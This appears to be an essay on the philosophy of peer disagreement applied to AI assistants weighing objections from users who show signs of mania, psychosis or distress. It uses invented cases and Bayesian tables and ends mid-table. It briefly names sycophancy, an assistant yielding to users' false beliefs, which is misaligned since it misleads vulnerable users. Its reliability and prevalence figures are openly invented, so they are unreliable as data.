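# Evidence of impaired reasoning as grounds for treating a user as less than an epistemic peer

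## What is an epistemic peer, and when should disagreement change a mind?

In epistemology, the study of knowledge and reasonable belief, an epistemic peer is someone as likely as you to be right on a given question, because their evidence and their ability to assess it are about as good as yours. Philosophers have worked on the subject in detail only since the start of this century. They mostly ask how a reasonable person responds on learning that a peer disagrees.

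The same question comes up whenever someone tells an AI assistant that it is wrong. Some of the people who do this are manic, psychotic or in acute distress, and an assistant that notices signs of this has to decide how much their objection should still count. To decide, it needs a theory of how epistemic peers should respond to disagreement and an account of what makes someone less than a peer.

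### Equal evidence and equal ability

Kelly (2006), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, counts two people as peers on a question if they are equally familiar with the relevant evidence and arguments, and are equals in general intellectual virtues such as intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias.

A person can have good evidence without good judgment, or the reverse. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, imagines a weather forecaster who has plenty of meteorological data but is very drunk. Elga then imagines her sober and reasoning well, but unaware that you have been seeding the clouds for rain. In both cases, you shouldn't simply adopt her forecast, but you shouldn't ignore it, since even a drunk forecaster with a satellite picture may know something you don't. Mental illness mostly affects judgment, so a person who is very unwell may still be the only one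 in the conversation who has seen the flat or read the landlord's letter.

Illness is a familiar reason why someone stops being an epistemic peer. Croce's *The Epistemology of Disagreement* gives the example of someone with recent episodes of memory loss who disagrees with their partner about where they went on holiday last year. The partner is better placed to know, so the person with memory loss should adopt the partner's view. Few philosophers dispute verdicts like that, but it is hard to find out who is worse placed, on which question, and by how much.

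Elga defines a peer on a claim as someone you think would be as likely as you to be mistaken if the two of you disagreed about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) lists factors that affect how likely a person is to be right, including evidence, ability, background knowledge, time spent, distractions and attentiveness, and points out that a strength in one can make up for a weakness in another. So a tired person with better evidence may be your peer by Elga's test but not by Kelly's. It is simplest to define peers by their likelihood of being right, and to treat evidence and ability as the two things that produce it. People are peers on particular questions, so your friend may be your equal at arithmetic but much worse than you at judging her own children.

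You usually can't tell whether someone is your epistemic peer. If a neighbour disagrees with you about whether property taxes will go up next year, you may have very little idea how the two of you compare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to guessing weights. Two people hardly ever weigh exactly the same, but if you have no idea who is heavier, you may as well plan as though they did. By the same reasoning, you should treat someone whose standing you don't know roughly as you would treat a peer. An assistant talking to a stranger is often in this position, and it would then need a reason to give the stranger's word less weight than a peer's.

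### Two friends and a restaurant bill

The stock example comes from *Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen 2007). Five people have dinner and agree to add a 20 per cent tip and split the total evenly. Christensen works out in his head that each share is $43 and feels sure of it. A friend does the same sum in her head and is just as sure that each share is $45. They have done this many times and nearly always agreed, and when they disagreed, she was right as often as he was. Tonight neither is especially tired or has had much more wine or coffee than the other.

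Christensen's verdict is that he should now give the two figures roughly equal confidence. (He shouldn't settle on $44. The compromise is over how confident to be in each answer, and $44 is a figure that neither of them has any reason to believe.)

Her answer counts against his because at least one of them has made a mistake, and nothing in the story makes it more likely to be her. Before they started, he knew that if they disagreed, his own working would look convincing to him, and he would have said that even in that case they were equally likely to be wrong. So he can't favor his answer now just because his working still looks right. Christensen compares this to two watches of the same make and age, both with good records. If one shows 4:10 and the other 4:20, the fact that you are wearing one of them is no reason to think it more accurate.

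Christensen designed the case so that he and his friend are equally likely to get the sum wrong, but slight evidence could change that. If he had felt unusually sleepy while doing the sum, or had seen his friend yawn, he would have had evidence about which of them was more likely to have made a mistake. The dispute would then be like one with someone he already knew was not a peer. A user who writes that she has been awake for three nights gives the assistant stronger evidence of impaired reasoning than a yawn would.

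### Evidence about the reasoner

Philosophers use the term "higher-order evidence" for evidence about how well someone has assessed the evidence, as opposed to first-order evidence, which is about the question itself. When diners split a restaurant bill, the printed total and the number of diners are first-order evidence. A diner's yawn is higher-order evidence because it bears only on how well that diner has done the sum. In *Higher-Order Evidence*, Christensen (2010) illustrates the difference with a weather forecast. An updated forecast may require you to change your mind about tomorrow's weather, but it doesn't suggest that you reasoned badly yesterday.

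The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* opens with a pilot, Aisha, who correctly works out from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then sees from her altitude that she is at risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs a person's reasoning while leaving them feeling perfectly clear-headed. She knows that pilots at that altitude get such calculations right only half the time. Many philosophers think she should now doubt her answer, and that it would be reckless to head out over the ocean. Others reply that thin air has nothing to do with how much fuel is in the tank. The first group has the stronger case, at least about what she should do next, because Aisha can't tell whether her reasoning is impaired by how clear-headed she feels. The same problem arises in mania, which can also make people feel sharper than they are.

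Disagreement is higher-order evidence too, since a friend's different total is a sign that you may have slipped. Chen and Worsnip, in *Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence*, argue that it is also first-order evidence. When a generally reliable person tells you the share is $45, her word is some evidence that it is $45, whatever it implies about your arithmetic. An assistant might have good grounds for thinking a user is too impaired to check its reasoning, and still learn something from what she says about her front door.

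### Three views of what a peer's disagreement requires

Conciliationism is the view that learning that a peer disagrees should move you substantially towards the peer's opinion. In its strictest form, the equal weight view, your peer's opinion counts for exactly as much as your own, so if you are 70 per cent confident and your peer is 30 per cent confident, you should both end up at 50. Elga defends this by imagining that you and a friend, whom you rate as your equal, judge a long series of close horse races and never learn the official results. If you stay 70 per cent sure in every dispute that you were right, you will end up extremely confident that you are the better judge, and your only grounds will be that your friend kept disagreeing with you, which is absurd. Conciliationists generally add a principle called Independence, that your reasons for discounting someone's disagreement must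 not rest on the reasoning in dispute. The obvious problem is what Elga calls spinelessness. Able people disagree about nearly every interesting question, and conciliationism seems to require you to give up your opinions on all of them. One critic has written an obituary for conciliationism, but Justin argues in *More Hope for Conciliationism* that it can still be defended.

On the steadfast view, you may sometimes keep your opinion unchanged when a peer disagrees. Kelly's early paper argues that if you have examined the evidence thoroughly, a peer's strong disagreement alone does not make it unreasonable to keep your belief. Your belief's reasonableness depends on which of you read the evidence correctly. Other defenders, among them Peter van Inwagen, appeal to private evidence, an insight or experience that you may have but can't share. Richard Feldman answers with two people at a window,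 both with good eyesight. One sees the dean standing on the lawn, and the other sees nobody there. Each has an experience that the other lacks, and surely both should become less sure. That seems a fair reply, since having private evidence gives you no reason to think it better than the other person's. Kelly's version has a different weakness. It permits only the person who is right to stand firm, but the one who has misread the evidence will usually feel just as entitled to do so.

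Kelly later moved to an intermediate position, the total evidence view. *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (Kelly, 2011) argues that what you should believe depends on the first-order and higher-order evidence taken together. Against the equal weight view, Kelly describes two peers whose shared evidence supports a hypothesis only to degree 0.3. Both misread it, one arriving at 0.7 and the other at 0.9. They split the difference, and on the equal weight view 0.8 is now the reasonable opinion for them to hold. Against ignoring peers altogether, Kelly imagines a mathematician who has proved a conjecture but whose colleagues, one after another, reject the proof. The proof is sound, but it would be unreasonable for the mathematician to stay as certain as before. One doubter should lower confidence in a strong proof only a little, but enough doubters can outweigh it. Kelly offers no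 general formula for combining the two kinds of evidence and doubts that there is one, which makes the view rather hard to apply.

Conciliationists and their opponents disagree about peers, but both let you give less weight to the opinion of someone you have good reason to think is less reliable, meaning less likely to judge the kind of question at issue correctly. Giving it less weight because of evidence about the person's judgment is called downgrading.

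### Psychosis, delusion, mania and acute distress

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, typically with delusions or hallucinations, such as hearing voices when nobody is speaking. It can occur with schizophrenia, severe depression or mania, drug use, and some physical illnesses. An episode may last days or months.

A delusion is a belief that a person holds firmly despite strong contrary evidence and that their culture doesn't explain. It is one symptom rather than a whole state like psychosis, and a person can have a single delusion for years while otherwise living an ordinary life.

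Mania is a period of abnormally high energy and elevated or irritable mood, often with little sleep, inflated confidence and risky decisions. Without treatment it tends to last for weeks, and severe episodes can include psychosis.

Acute distress is intense fear, grief, panic or despair that a person is feeling now, whether or not they have a mental disorder. A panic attack usually ends within an hour, while fresh grief can come and go for months. Almost everyone goes through acute distress at some time, and it need not involve losing contact with reality.

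These states differ in kind as well as duration, so "impaired" is a poor label for all of them. A terrified person may be unable to add up a column of numbers this evening but do it easily tomorrow, while someone with one fixed delusion may add it up correctly on both days.

### Why the question arises for assistants

An assistant that yields to every objection will end up confirming whatever false beliefs its users press on it. AI researchers use the term sycophancy for the underlying tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. For someone awake at four in the morning with a frightening idea, an assistant that expresses doubt and then agrees after two protests may be worse than no assistant, because its agreement looks like a second opinion but only repeats the user's own.

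An assistant that never yields fails a different set of people. Users are often right because they have the document in front of them, know their own medical history, and notice when the assistant has misread a date. Keeping a stated position is a fault when the user has just supplied the correction, however kind the assistant's tone.

The assistant can't always avoid the problem by suspending judgment, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes disagreements about what to believe from disagreements about what to do. A doctor who can't decide between surgery and medication may have no opinion about which is better, but while she hesitates the patient goes without surgery. An assistant's reply is also an action. "I can't tell whether your neighbour has been in your flat" may be the right reply, but it will still affect the person who reads it.

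### Two users

Take an invented user, Ruth, who has not slept for three nights. In one long conversation with an assistant she disputes three things.

The first disagreement is about Ruth's rent arrears. She has typed in that her rent is £840 a month, that three months are due and that she has paid £500. The assistant calculates that she owes £2,020, but Ruth insists that it is £1,720. If those figures are complete, she and the assistant have the same evidence, and anyone can check the sum. But a £300 cash payment that she forgot to mention would also explain the difference, and only Ruth could know about that.

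Ruth also says that her neighbour comes into her flat while she is out, and the assistant doubts it. She has far more evidence about this than the assistant does. She knows whether there are scratches on the lock and whether the last tenant gave him a key. The assistant has only her messages and a general sense that such intrusions are uncommon, and her lack of sleep doesn't make them less likely.

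Finally, Ruth says that television presenters read her thoughts, and the assistant denies it. Unlike the assistant, she has experienced a presenter seeming to answer what she has just been thinking. This is private evidence of the kind van Inwagen had in mind, but it gives her claim little support. Common knowledge about how television works counts against the claim, and the assistant has at least as much of that knowledge as she does. Whether such a strange belief is also evidence about the state of her judgment is a separate and more awkward question.

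Ruth is equally short of sleep throughout, but her evidence changes. A single verdict on her general judgment would not reflect that.

The other user, Owen, is sixty and sleeps well. He has asked whether healthy men his age should have routine PSA tests, which are blood tests that look for early signs of prostate cancer. He rejects the assistant's answer that the benefits do not clearly outweigh the harms, a question on which doctors also disagree. Some days he argues calmly, and other days he is furious and types in capitals. Neither his temper nor his opinion is a sign of psychosis or mania, so a criterion for treating Ruth as less than an epistemic peer is faulty if it also applies to Owen.

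## How does impairment lower the weight of someone's disagreement?

Philosophers disagree about how to respond when a peer objects. But according to Christensen's *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, all sides accept that a dissenter's fatigue or intoxication affects how far the dissent should move you, as do intelligence, diligence and bias. An assistant can therefore take some account of Ruth's three sleepless nights without first choosing between conciliationism and the steadfast view. It still has to decide how much weight to give them, and for which of her claims.

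In the University of Notre Dame's lecture slides *What should I believe when people disagree with me?*, you and a friend watch a close horse race and disagree about which horse won. You would feel no pressure to change your mind if your friend was drunk, or was looking down at his phone during the race. According to the slides, he isn't your peer in either case. That seems right, but only the friend on his phone missed the finish. The drunk friend, like the drunk weather forecaster, may know something you don't, and so may Ruth, who lives in the flat she is worried about.

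Elga separates rating an adviser's judgment from using her opinion once you have rated her. He offers no general method for the rating, which he calls a "huge, difficult, and domain-specific matter", because judging a dentist is very different from judging a gossipy neighbour. For mania or panic, the rating has to come from clinical evidence. Once you have a rating, you can work out fairly exactly how much her disagreement should move you.

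### A peer on cool days

Suppose your friend, unlike you, can't think straight in hot weather. Before either of you considered some question, you were 80 per cent confident that if you disagreed about it on a hot day, she would be the one who was mistaken. You then disagree on a hot day. Elga holds that you should now be 80 per cent confident that she is wrong, however good her record is over the whole year.

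The general rule is that when you disagree with someone, you should be as confident that you are right as you would be if you knew the circumstances of the disagreement but had not yet reasoned about the disputed question. The circumstances can include how much coffee each of you has drunk, how much scratch paper you had and how sure each of you felt. They can't include the details of your working, because you would have to work through the disputed question again to assess them.

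Elga defines a peer by whom you expect to be mistaken if the two of you disagree. The intellectual virtues on Kelly's list don't change from one night to the next, so a thoughtful person who hasn't slept for days is still thoughtful. Elga replies that it would be odd to call someone your peer on an occasion when you expect her to be the mistaken one, whatever her intellectual virtues.

A history of manic episodes makes another episode more likely at some time, but it gives an assistant little reason to discount what someone says while she is well. An episode also doesn't undermine the opinions she formed before it. If Ruth decided in the spring, when she was sleeping well, that her landlord was overcharging her, that opinion deserves as much weight now as it did then, even if she repeats it at four in the morning during an episode.

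### When the impaired reasoner is you

Most cases in the literature concern evidence of one's own impairment. In the best known, Christensen volunteers for a drug trial. The drug leaves people feeling normal but makes 80 per cent of them get logic puzzles wrong almost every time. He watches videos of earlier subjects defending absurd answers with complete confidence. Then he drinks a coffee and tries a practice question: if all bulls are fierce and Ferdinand is not a fierce bull, what must be true? He is sure the only conclusion that follows is that Ferdinand is not a bull. The experimenters then tell him that the drug was in the coffee.

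His answer is correct, and he may be one of the 20 per cent who are immune. Christensen still thinks he should lose most of his confidence, and asks whether he would be reasonable to bet heavily on the answer, or to prescribe a dose to a critically ill patient based on similar reasoning that no one else had checked. He can't argue that he must be immune because he got the puzzle right, since the people in the videos could have argued the same thing. In a more ordinary example, a medical resident should go back over her diagnosis if, after prescribing a treatment, she learns from a nurse that she has been awake for 36 hours.

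Elga's pilot, who is at risk of hypoxia, is in the same position. On the view that she should doubt her answer, *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* spells out how much. If pilots in her condition do no better than chance, she should return to the confidence she had before she read her dials, whether that was 50 or 80 per cent, because her judgement, treated as an instrument's reading, gives her no reason to change it.

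Standard probability theory can handle an unreliable friend or thermometer, but the paper argues that this simple treatment fails when you doubt your own grasp of what the evidence supports. An assistant weighing a user's word is in a situation more like the one with the unreliable friend, so it can use the simple treatment.

Evidence of impairment also matters more to the person who may be impaired than to others working on the same problem. Christensen imagines taking part in a trial of a drug that disrupts algebra, with a 50 per cent chance that he has swallowed the real pill. That should greatly reduce his confidence in his own algebra, but anyone else working on the same problem can ignore it. Similarly, in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a pilot's lack of oxygen gives someone reading the same charts and dials on the ground no reason for doubt. In the same way,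 Ruth's exhaustion doesn't cast doubt on the assistant's sum. It affects only how much her different total counts as evidence about whether that sum is right.

### Removing a reason for doubt

The assistant calculates that Ruth owes £2,020, but she says she owes £1,720. Her disagreement is evidence that the assistant made a mistake, so its confidence should fall. The assistant then considers that she has not slept for three nights. Exhausted people often get sums wrong, so her answer is weaker evidence that the assistant made a mistake, and the assistant should regain some of its confidence.

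Disagreement from someone whose reasoning is impaired is much like an alarm from a smoke detector with a faulty sensor. If the alarm goes off and you then remember the fault, you can be less worried about a fire than you were a moment ago. But the fault is no evidence that the house is safe. It takes you back towards whatever you had reason to believe before the alarm, so if you had already smelled burning, you still have reason to worry.

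Anyone who discounts an opponent's view because the opponent seems impaired ought to be cautious, since the discount always favours the person applying it by letting them keep the opinion they already had. In the drug and hypoxia cases, the evidence is of one's own impairment, which makes a person less sure of their opinion, and few people go looking for it.

### The arithmetic

Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether Ruth owes more than £2,000. The assistant says yes and is 90 per cent confident, which is odds of nine to one. Let r be Ruth's reliability, the probability that her answer to this kind of question is correct. (Reliability is the right thing to measure here. In an interview with 3:16 AM, Christensen explains that conciliationism rests on doubts about a person's reliability, and not on doubts about their rationality.)

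If the assistant is right, Ruth will disagree only if she is wrong, which has probability 1 − r. If the assistant is wrong, she will disagree only if she is right, which has probability r. Her disagreement is therefore r/(1 − r) times as likely if the assistant is wrong as if it is right. By Bayes' theorem, the assistant should divide its odds of being right by that number.

| Ruth's reliability | Odds divided by | Assistant's confidence, starting from 0.90 |
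|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (a peer) | 9 | 0.50 |
| 0.78 | about 3.5 | about 0.72 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | about 0.86 |
| 0.5 (a coin toss) | 1 | 0.90 |

The row for 0.78 is the most realistic, because an assistant seldom knows that someone is impaired. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that Ruth is so tired that she is guessing, and a 70 per cent chance that she is as reliable as usual. Her effective reliability is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.78. All these figures are invented. Research would have to establish how much a given state lowers reliability and how often an assistant is right to suspect it.

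An assistant can easily count a disagreement twice. Someone who is guessing will dispute the assistant's answer half the time, while a well person with a reliability of 0.9 will do so only 18 per cent of the time, so Ruth's disagreement raises the probability that she is impaired from 30 per cent to about 54 per cent. Putting the new figure back into the formula would raise the assistant's confidence in its answer from 0.72 to 0.81. This would be wrong, because 0.72 already allows for the possibility that Ruth disagreed because she was guessing. An assistant makes the same mistake without calculating anything if it becomes suspicious of a user because she objected, and then dismisses the objection because of that suspicion.

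### What a discount can do

An objection keeps most of its force when the assistant only moderately suspects impairment. If there is a 30 per cent chance that Ruth is guessing, the assistant's confidence still falls from 0.90 to 0.72, which is low enough that it should redo the sum. Even disagreement from someone known to be right only six times in ten should lower its confidence by a few percentage points.

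Like peerhood, the rating applies to a particular claim, not to the person as a whole. Ruth could be very bad at subtraction tonight and still know what day her rent is due.

The weight of a user's disagreement will vary most where she has evidence that the assistant lacks. A disputant doesn't have to be your equal for her word to count, as Chen and Worsnip argue. She only has to be better than chance, and she may have seen something that you haven't. Suppose Ruth says that her neighbour has been in her flat, and the assistant is 90 per cent confident that this is false, just because such intrusions are rare. If Ruth were well, she might be right about this 95 times in 100, and her word should lower the assistant's confidence to 32 per cent. If three days without sleep reduce that to 70 times in 100, her word should still lower the assistant's confidence considerably, to 79 per cent.

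A tired user's reasons can matter more than her opinion. If she uploads a bank statement showing the £300 payment, the assistant can read it for itself, and her tiredness doesn't affect what is printed there. The assistant should then change its answer, though it is still right to think her arithmetic is poor. Giving less weight to a user's judgment therefore doesn't require the assistant to hold its ground against her.

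An assistant can also keep its view without giving a user's disagreement less weight. Suppose Ruth believes that television presenters can read her thoughts, and the assistant is 99.99 per cent confident, from common knowledge about television, that they can't. If it gives her disagreement the weight it would give to a well person with a reliability of 0.9, it divides its odds of 9,999 to one by nine and is still 99.9 per cent confident. It can therefore tell her that it doesn't believe this without first deciding whether she is ill, though whether she needs help is a separate question.

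Discounting the user's disagreement does not make a weak answer stronger. If the assistant was only 60 per cent confident and Ruth is guessing because she is exhausted, it is still only 60 per cent confident after she objects, since her exhaustion is not evidence about whether the answer was right.

### Knowing that you are sober

Lackey (2008), in *A justificationist view of disagreement's epistemic significance*, offers a way to discount a dissenter without specific evidence that they are impaired. On her account, the force of a disagreement depends on how much justified confidence I had in my belief and on what I know about my own situation. In examples that Besong quotes in *Disagreeing with Confidence*, I may know that I am not depressed, exhausted or suffering side effects from medication, without knowing all of this about you. If I am also highly and justifiably confident, say about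 where to find a restaurant I have been eating at for 15 years, and you disagree, I can reasonably conclude that something is wrong with you.

The odds formula gives her some support. Suppose a question is so easy that a well person gets it right 999 times in 1,000. You know that you are well, but there is a 2 per cent chance that the other person is so impaired that he does no better than a coin toss. If he disagrees, you should be about 92 per cent confident that you are right. If you knew that he was well too, you should be only 50 per cent confident. The difference arises because even a 2 per cent chance that he is impaired is much larger than the 0.1 per cent chance that a well person would get such an easy question wrong.

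The effect almost disappears on harder questions. If unimpaired people are right only nine times in ten, the same 2 per cent chance raises your confidence from 50 per cent to about 52. The effect disappears entirely, on any question, if you are just as likely to be impaired without knowing it. *Personal Information as Symmetry Breaker in Disagreements* (2021) objects to the argument partly on this ground, since people can be wrong about their own states and many beliefs have distorting causes that the believer can't see. The article adds that both parties can use the argument. Ruth can use it against the assistant, because she knows that she is sober and sincere but doesn't know what is going on inside the assistant.

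Besong objects that personal information licenses dogmatism. Keith sees a man steal a library book and recognises him as his student Tom Grabit. When Keith calls out Tom's name, the thief runs. Keith's colleague Terence says Tom had told him he would be at a conference thousands of miles away, and that Tom has an identical twin. Keith was justifiably very confident, and he knows more about his own state of mind than about Terence's. On the most natural reading of Lackey, Keith can stay as confident as he was, which is surely wrong. He should be less confident because there may be a twin, and he would have to rule that out even if Terence had been drinking.

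Not knowing whether a user is well gives an assistant very little reason to discount what he says. It knows nothing about Owen's mental health, and the value of PSA testing is a hard question, so its ignorance gives it almost no reason to discount his view. It has a better reason to discount what Ruth says, because she has told it that she hasn't slept.

### Errors that aren't independent

The formula assumes that the user is no more or less likely to be wrong when the assistant is wrong, which is often false. Suppose the assistant is wrong on 10 questions in every 100 and the user on 22. If their errors are independent, the assistant's confidence when they disagree should be 0.72, as before. But a badly worded tenancy agreement might mislead both of them, so that they are wrong together on six questions. Only the assistant is then wrong on four questions and only the user on 16, so the assistant's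 confidence when they disagree should be 0.80. Shared sources of error therefore make a disagreement favour the more reliable party even more. They also make agreement between the two weaker evidence that they are right.

The problem is more serious when the user's objection depends on what the assistant has said. Someone who is irritable and combative may dispute almost any answer. If she would have objected just as readily to the right answer as to a wrong one, her objection is no evidence that the answer is wrong, even if she would have judged well had the assistant asked for her view first.

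An assistant can also give too much weight to repeated objections. Suppose that Ruth's reliability is 0.6 and that she objects six times without adding anything new. If the assistant treats each message as an independent opinion, it will divide its odds by 1.5 six times. Its confidence will fall from 90 per cent to about 44 per cent, and it will give up a good answer because she was persistent. The assistant should count the repeated objection once and lower its confidence further only in response to a new reason or new evidence.

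The formula also assumes that a person is equally reliable whichever answer is true, which isn't so when someone is frightened. A frightened person might report an intruder 95 per cent of the time when there has been one and 60 per cent of the time when there hasn't. The ratio of these rates, about 1.6, determines how much her report counts, and it lowers the assistant's confidence that nobody came in from 90 per cent to about 85. Her saying that nobody had come in would be unusually good evidence, because she would hardly ever say it if someone had.

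Some impaired people might even do worse than chance. In Christensen's trial, the drug makes most subjects get the puzzle wrong almost every time, so the subjects' overall reliability could be around 0.2. If someone like that disagreed with the assistant on a yes-or-no question, the assistant should multiply its odds of being right by four, which would raise its confidence from 90 per cent to 97.

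It is strange to treat anyone's word as evidence for the opposite, and there is rarely a good reason to do so. Chen and Worsnip point out that an unreliable way of forming beliefs is not the same as one that reliably leads to false beliefs. The assistant would need to know that the user is more likely to say something when it is false than when it is true. A panicking man may well say he is having a heart attack when he isn't, but he is no less likely to say so when he is. His word may be very weak evidence, but it shouldn't make a heart attack seem less likely. In practice, 0.5 is a sensible floor for the user's estimated reliability.

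### Whether downgrading is needed at all

Kelly's early paper defends the steadfast view, on which an assistant that has read the evidence correctly may keep its answer. Elga, who rejects this view, distinguishes an extreme form, on which the person who is right need not move toward the other's view at all, from a modest form, on which they may move less than halfway. Ruth's lack of sleep is irrelevant on the extreme form. If the assistant's sum is correct, it can disregard her objection, and if its sum is wrong, her tiredness does not justify keeping it. On the modest form, her objection has some force, which her tiredness reduces.

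Michael Titelbaum defends the extreme position by arguing that facts about what the evidence supports are a priori, or knowable without experience, and that information about the reasoner can't defeat them. Chen and Worsnip reply that even if he is right, a disagreement still counts as ordinary testimony. If so, a steadfast theorist still needs to know how reliable she is.

David Enoch reaches a steadfast conclusion by a different argument, which Lee sets out and criticises in *When Self-Trust and Peer-Trust Collide*. Enoch argues that I can judge your reliability only by how often you seem to me to be right. When you seem to me to be wrong, that counts against your reliability, so I should now trust you less than myself unless I have a special reason not to, such as being drunk. Lee objects that I know I make mistakes too, and that if I thought us equally reliable until now, this mistake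 is as likely to be mine. Enoch's argument is especially unsuitable for an assistant because it would let the assistant downgrade every user who disagreed with it, and Owen would lose as much standing as Ruth.

Kelly's later view, on which all the evidence is weighed together, leaves a modest role for downgrading. The user's opinion is part of that evidence, and her impairment reduces its weight. Worsnip (2014), in *What Disagreement about Disagreement?*, takes a similarly moderate view, on which the need to give ground depends on resilience, or roughly how well a degree of confidence stands up to further evidence. On either view, a discount matters little when the assistant has a completed calculation, and much more when it has only a general sense of what is likely, as with the neighbour and the flat. Questions of the second kind are often the ones the user knows most about, so a mistaken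 discount does the most damage there.

Downgrading may also be unnecessary when the evidence allows more than one reasonable opinion. Kelly describes two people with the same evidence, one 70 per cent confident in a hypothesis and the other slightly less so, who each recognise that the other's opinion is reasonable. He sees no reason for either to change their confidence. Defenders of the equal weight view can reply that a body of evidence supports only one degree of confidence, but Kelly thinks this is too strict. It does seem too strict for questions like Owen's, since doctors who have read the same trials of PSA testing weigh the benefits and harms differently. The assistant and Owen can therefore keep their different answers even if neither is impaired.

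## Can a strange belief be evidence that the believer is impaired?

Ruth told the assistant that she hadn't slept for three nights, which is a reason to doubt her judgment whatever the two of them are arguing about. Often an assistant has no evidence of this kind. If she had never mentioned sleep, had written in ordinary sentences, and had said only that television presenters read her thoughts, the assistant might reason that anyone who believes this is probably unwell, and that an unwell person's word counts for little. Its only reason to discount her disagreement would then be its own view that presenters don't read her thoughts, which is the view she disputes.

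### Why a critic's error can't be the reason for dismissing the critic

Christensen's Independence principle is meant to rule out this kind of circular reasoning. It requires you to judge how much weight someone's opinion on a question deserves without relying on the reasoning behind your own opinion on that question. Otherwise you could dismiss anyone who disagrees with you, however reliable she usually is, by arguing that you are right and she is therefore wrong. An amateur could dismiss any number of experts that way. Christensen thinks the two camps fundamentally disagree about this principle, since steadfast theorists let you use the disputed reasoning when you judge your critic.

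Independence still lets you use plenty of evidence. Christensen (2014), in *Disagreement and Public Controversy*, describes a school music contest. You think Kirsten played much better than Aksel, the man in the next seat thinks the opposite, and then you find out that he is Aksel's father. You can more or less ignore his opinion, because parents overrate their children. Your belief about parents may be wrong, and it may even be less reliable than your arithmetic, but it doesn't depend on what you thought of the two performances. You can also consider the mere fact that you disagree, and how you reached your answer, such as whether you used a calculator.

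Independence also doesn't require you to move towards the view of everyone you can't refute. Christensen imagines a man in a foil hat who has seen Elvis in his waffle and says that nearly everyone else is deluded. The man disputes so much that you have almost no undisputed premises from which to judge him. If you had to move towards his view unless you could show from undisputed premises that you were better placed to judge, you would have to give up most of what you believe. Christensen says you should move towards someone's view only to the extent that you have good independent reason to think they are about as well informed as you and about as likely to have reasoned well. You have little reason to think that of the man in the hat. An assistant usually has some reason to think it of a stranger who disputes one thing, since most people are right about everyday facts of their own lives,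 such as their rent or their front door.

The exact wording of the principle is still in dispute. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) presents new counterexamples to it and proposes a revised version to avoid them.

### A share bigger than the whole bill

The hardest case for Independence is a variation on the restaurant bill. Your friend calculates that each share is $450, which is more than the whole table's bill. Obviously you needn't take this seriously. If someone asked why, you would say that a share can't be bigger than the bill, which is also your reason for thinking your share isn't $450. So you seem to be violating Independence, and to be right to do so.

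Being very confident isn't enough to justify keeping your belief when someone disagrees. Christensen shows this with a million-ticket lottery in which each ticket's entry is the sum of three six-digit numbers printed on it. You add up the numbers on your friend's ticket, find that the total doesn't match the winning number, and are extremely confident that she has lost. Then she adds them up and says she has won. Unless she is joking, your confidence should fall sharply, because one of you has added wrong and it could easily be you.

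On Christensen's account, the $450 case is different because you have not only done mental arithmetic but also checked whether the answer is possible. This check goes wrong much less often than mental arithmetic, and your friend almost certainly hasn't made it, since anyone who did would reject $450 at once. You would have rejected it too if you had got it yourself. So your reason for thinking the mistake is hers is a fact about the methods each of you used.

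Christensen treats a less absurd case the same way. You work out the bill several times with pencil, paper and a calculator, and get $43 every time. Your friend says she has been just as careful, but she gets $45. Two people who had really done this would almost never get different answers, so something odd must have happened. As in Lackey's argument about knowing that you are sober, you can rule out that you are drunk, ill or joking, but not that she is. He points out that you could have worked out this reasoning before you saw the bill, so it can't depend on your sum.

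Lackey herself thinks such cases show the opposite, that Independence is false, because your justified confidence in your own answer is what makes you suspect your friend. Ernest Sosa agrees that only the disagreement gives you grounds for no longer treating your friend as a peer. Lackey, Sosa and Christensen would all treat the friend the same way.

Kelly's much shorter explanation is that you know the total bill, and on that evidence it would be completely unreasonable to give $450 any real credence, no matter who believes it. Kelly thinks the case is awkward for the equal weight view, since even someone with an excellent record may one day give a ridiculous answer.

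Kelly's explanation has an advantage for an assistant because it concerns only the bill, so it gives a reason to reject the answer without suggesting anything about the friend's health. Christensen's implies only that the friend skipped a check. She may just have put the decimal point in the wrong place, since $450 is ten times $45. People make slips like that far more often than they become psychotic, so an assistant that inferred illness from an absurd total would nearly always be mistaken. But Kelly's explanation has the same weakness as his steadfast view, which is that someone who has misread the evidence can use it too. Christensen's is safer when an assistant can point to a reliable check that the user evidently hasn't made.

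Suppose Ruth had said that she owed £3,000. Three months at £840 comes to £2,520 even if she has paid nothing, so the assistant could reject £3,000 as the answer to that sum. It should still ask about late fees, which are much more likely than the equivalent in Christensen's example, a secretly ordered bottle of extremely expensive wine. The assistant has no such check on the claim about the neighbour, because an intrusion is possible. It has something close to one for the claim about the presenters, since a television broadcast carries nothing from the viewer's head to the studio. That gives the assistant good reason to keep its opinion, but it would need a further argument to infer that Ruth is ill.

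### Signs inside and outside the dispute

An assistant can notice some signs of impairment without having a view on the disputed claim that the neighbour has a key. The user may say that she has slept for only two hours since Sunday, or even that she is having an episode. Her writing may be disorganised, with sentences that change subject halfway through, or it may have changed suddenly since last week.

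Other signs suggest impairment only if you already assume the disputed belief is false, though this isn't always obvious. If a user keeps a log of her neighbour's movements and won't accept reassurance, this looks like a symptom only if you have decided that the neighbour is innocent. A useful test is what you would expect to see if she were right. A woman whose neighbour really was letting himself into her home would be frightened, write at four in the morning, keep a log, and get angry with an assistant that doubted her.

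Sleeplessness makes Ruth worse at subtraction whatever its cause. But it is weaker evidence of mania than it would be if she had nothing to be afraid of, because a real intruder could be keeping her awake.

### Who makes such claims

The disputed content can still be legitimate evidence of impairment. Christensen gives the example of a friend who is confident that she is the messiah. People who study mental illness recognise this belief as a sign of it, and your knowledge that people who say such things tend to be mentally ill doesn't depend on any inquiry into whether your friend is the messiah.

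Take 100,000 users, of whom 1,000 are psychotic, and compare two of the things that Ruth says. All the figures are invented.

| | "Presenters read my thoughts" | "Someone has been coming into my flat" |
|---|---|---|
| Psychotic users who say it | 50 | 100 |
| Other users who say it | 1 | 300 |
| Share of those saying it who are psychotic | 98% | 25% |
| Share of those saying it who are right | 0% | 61% |

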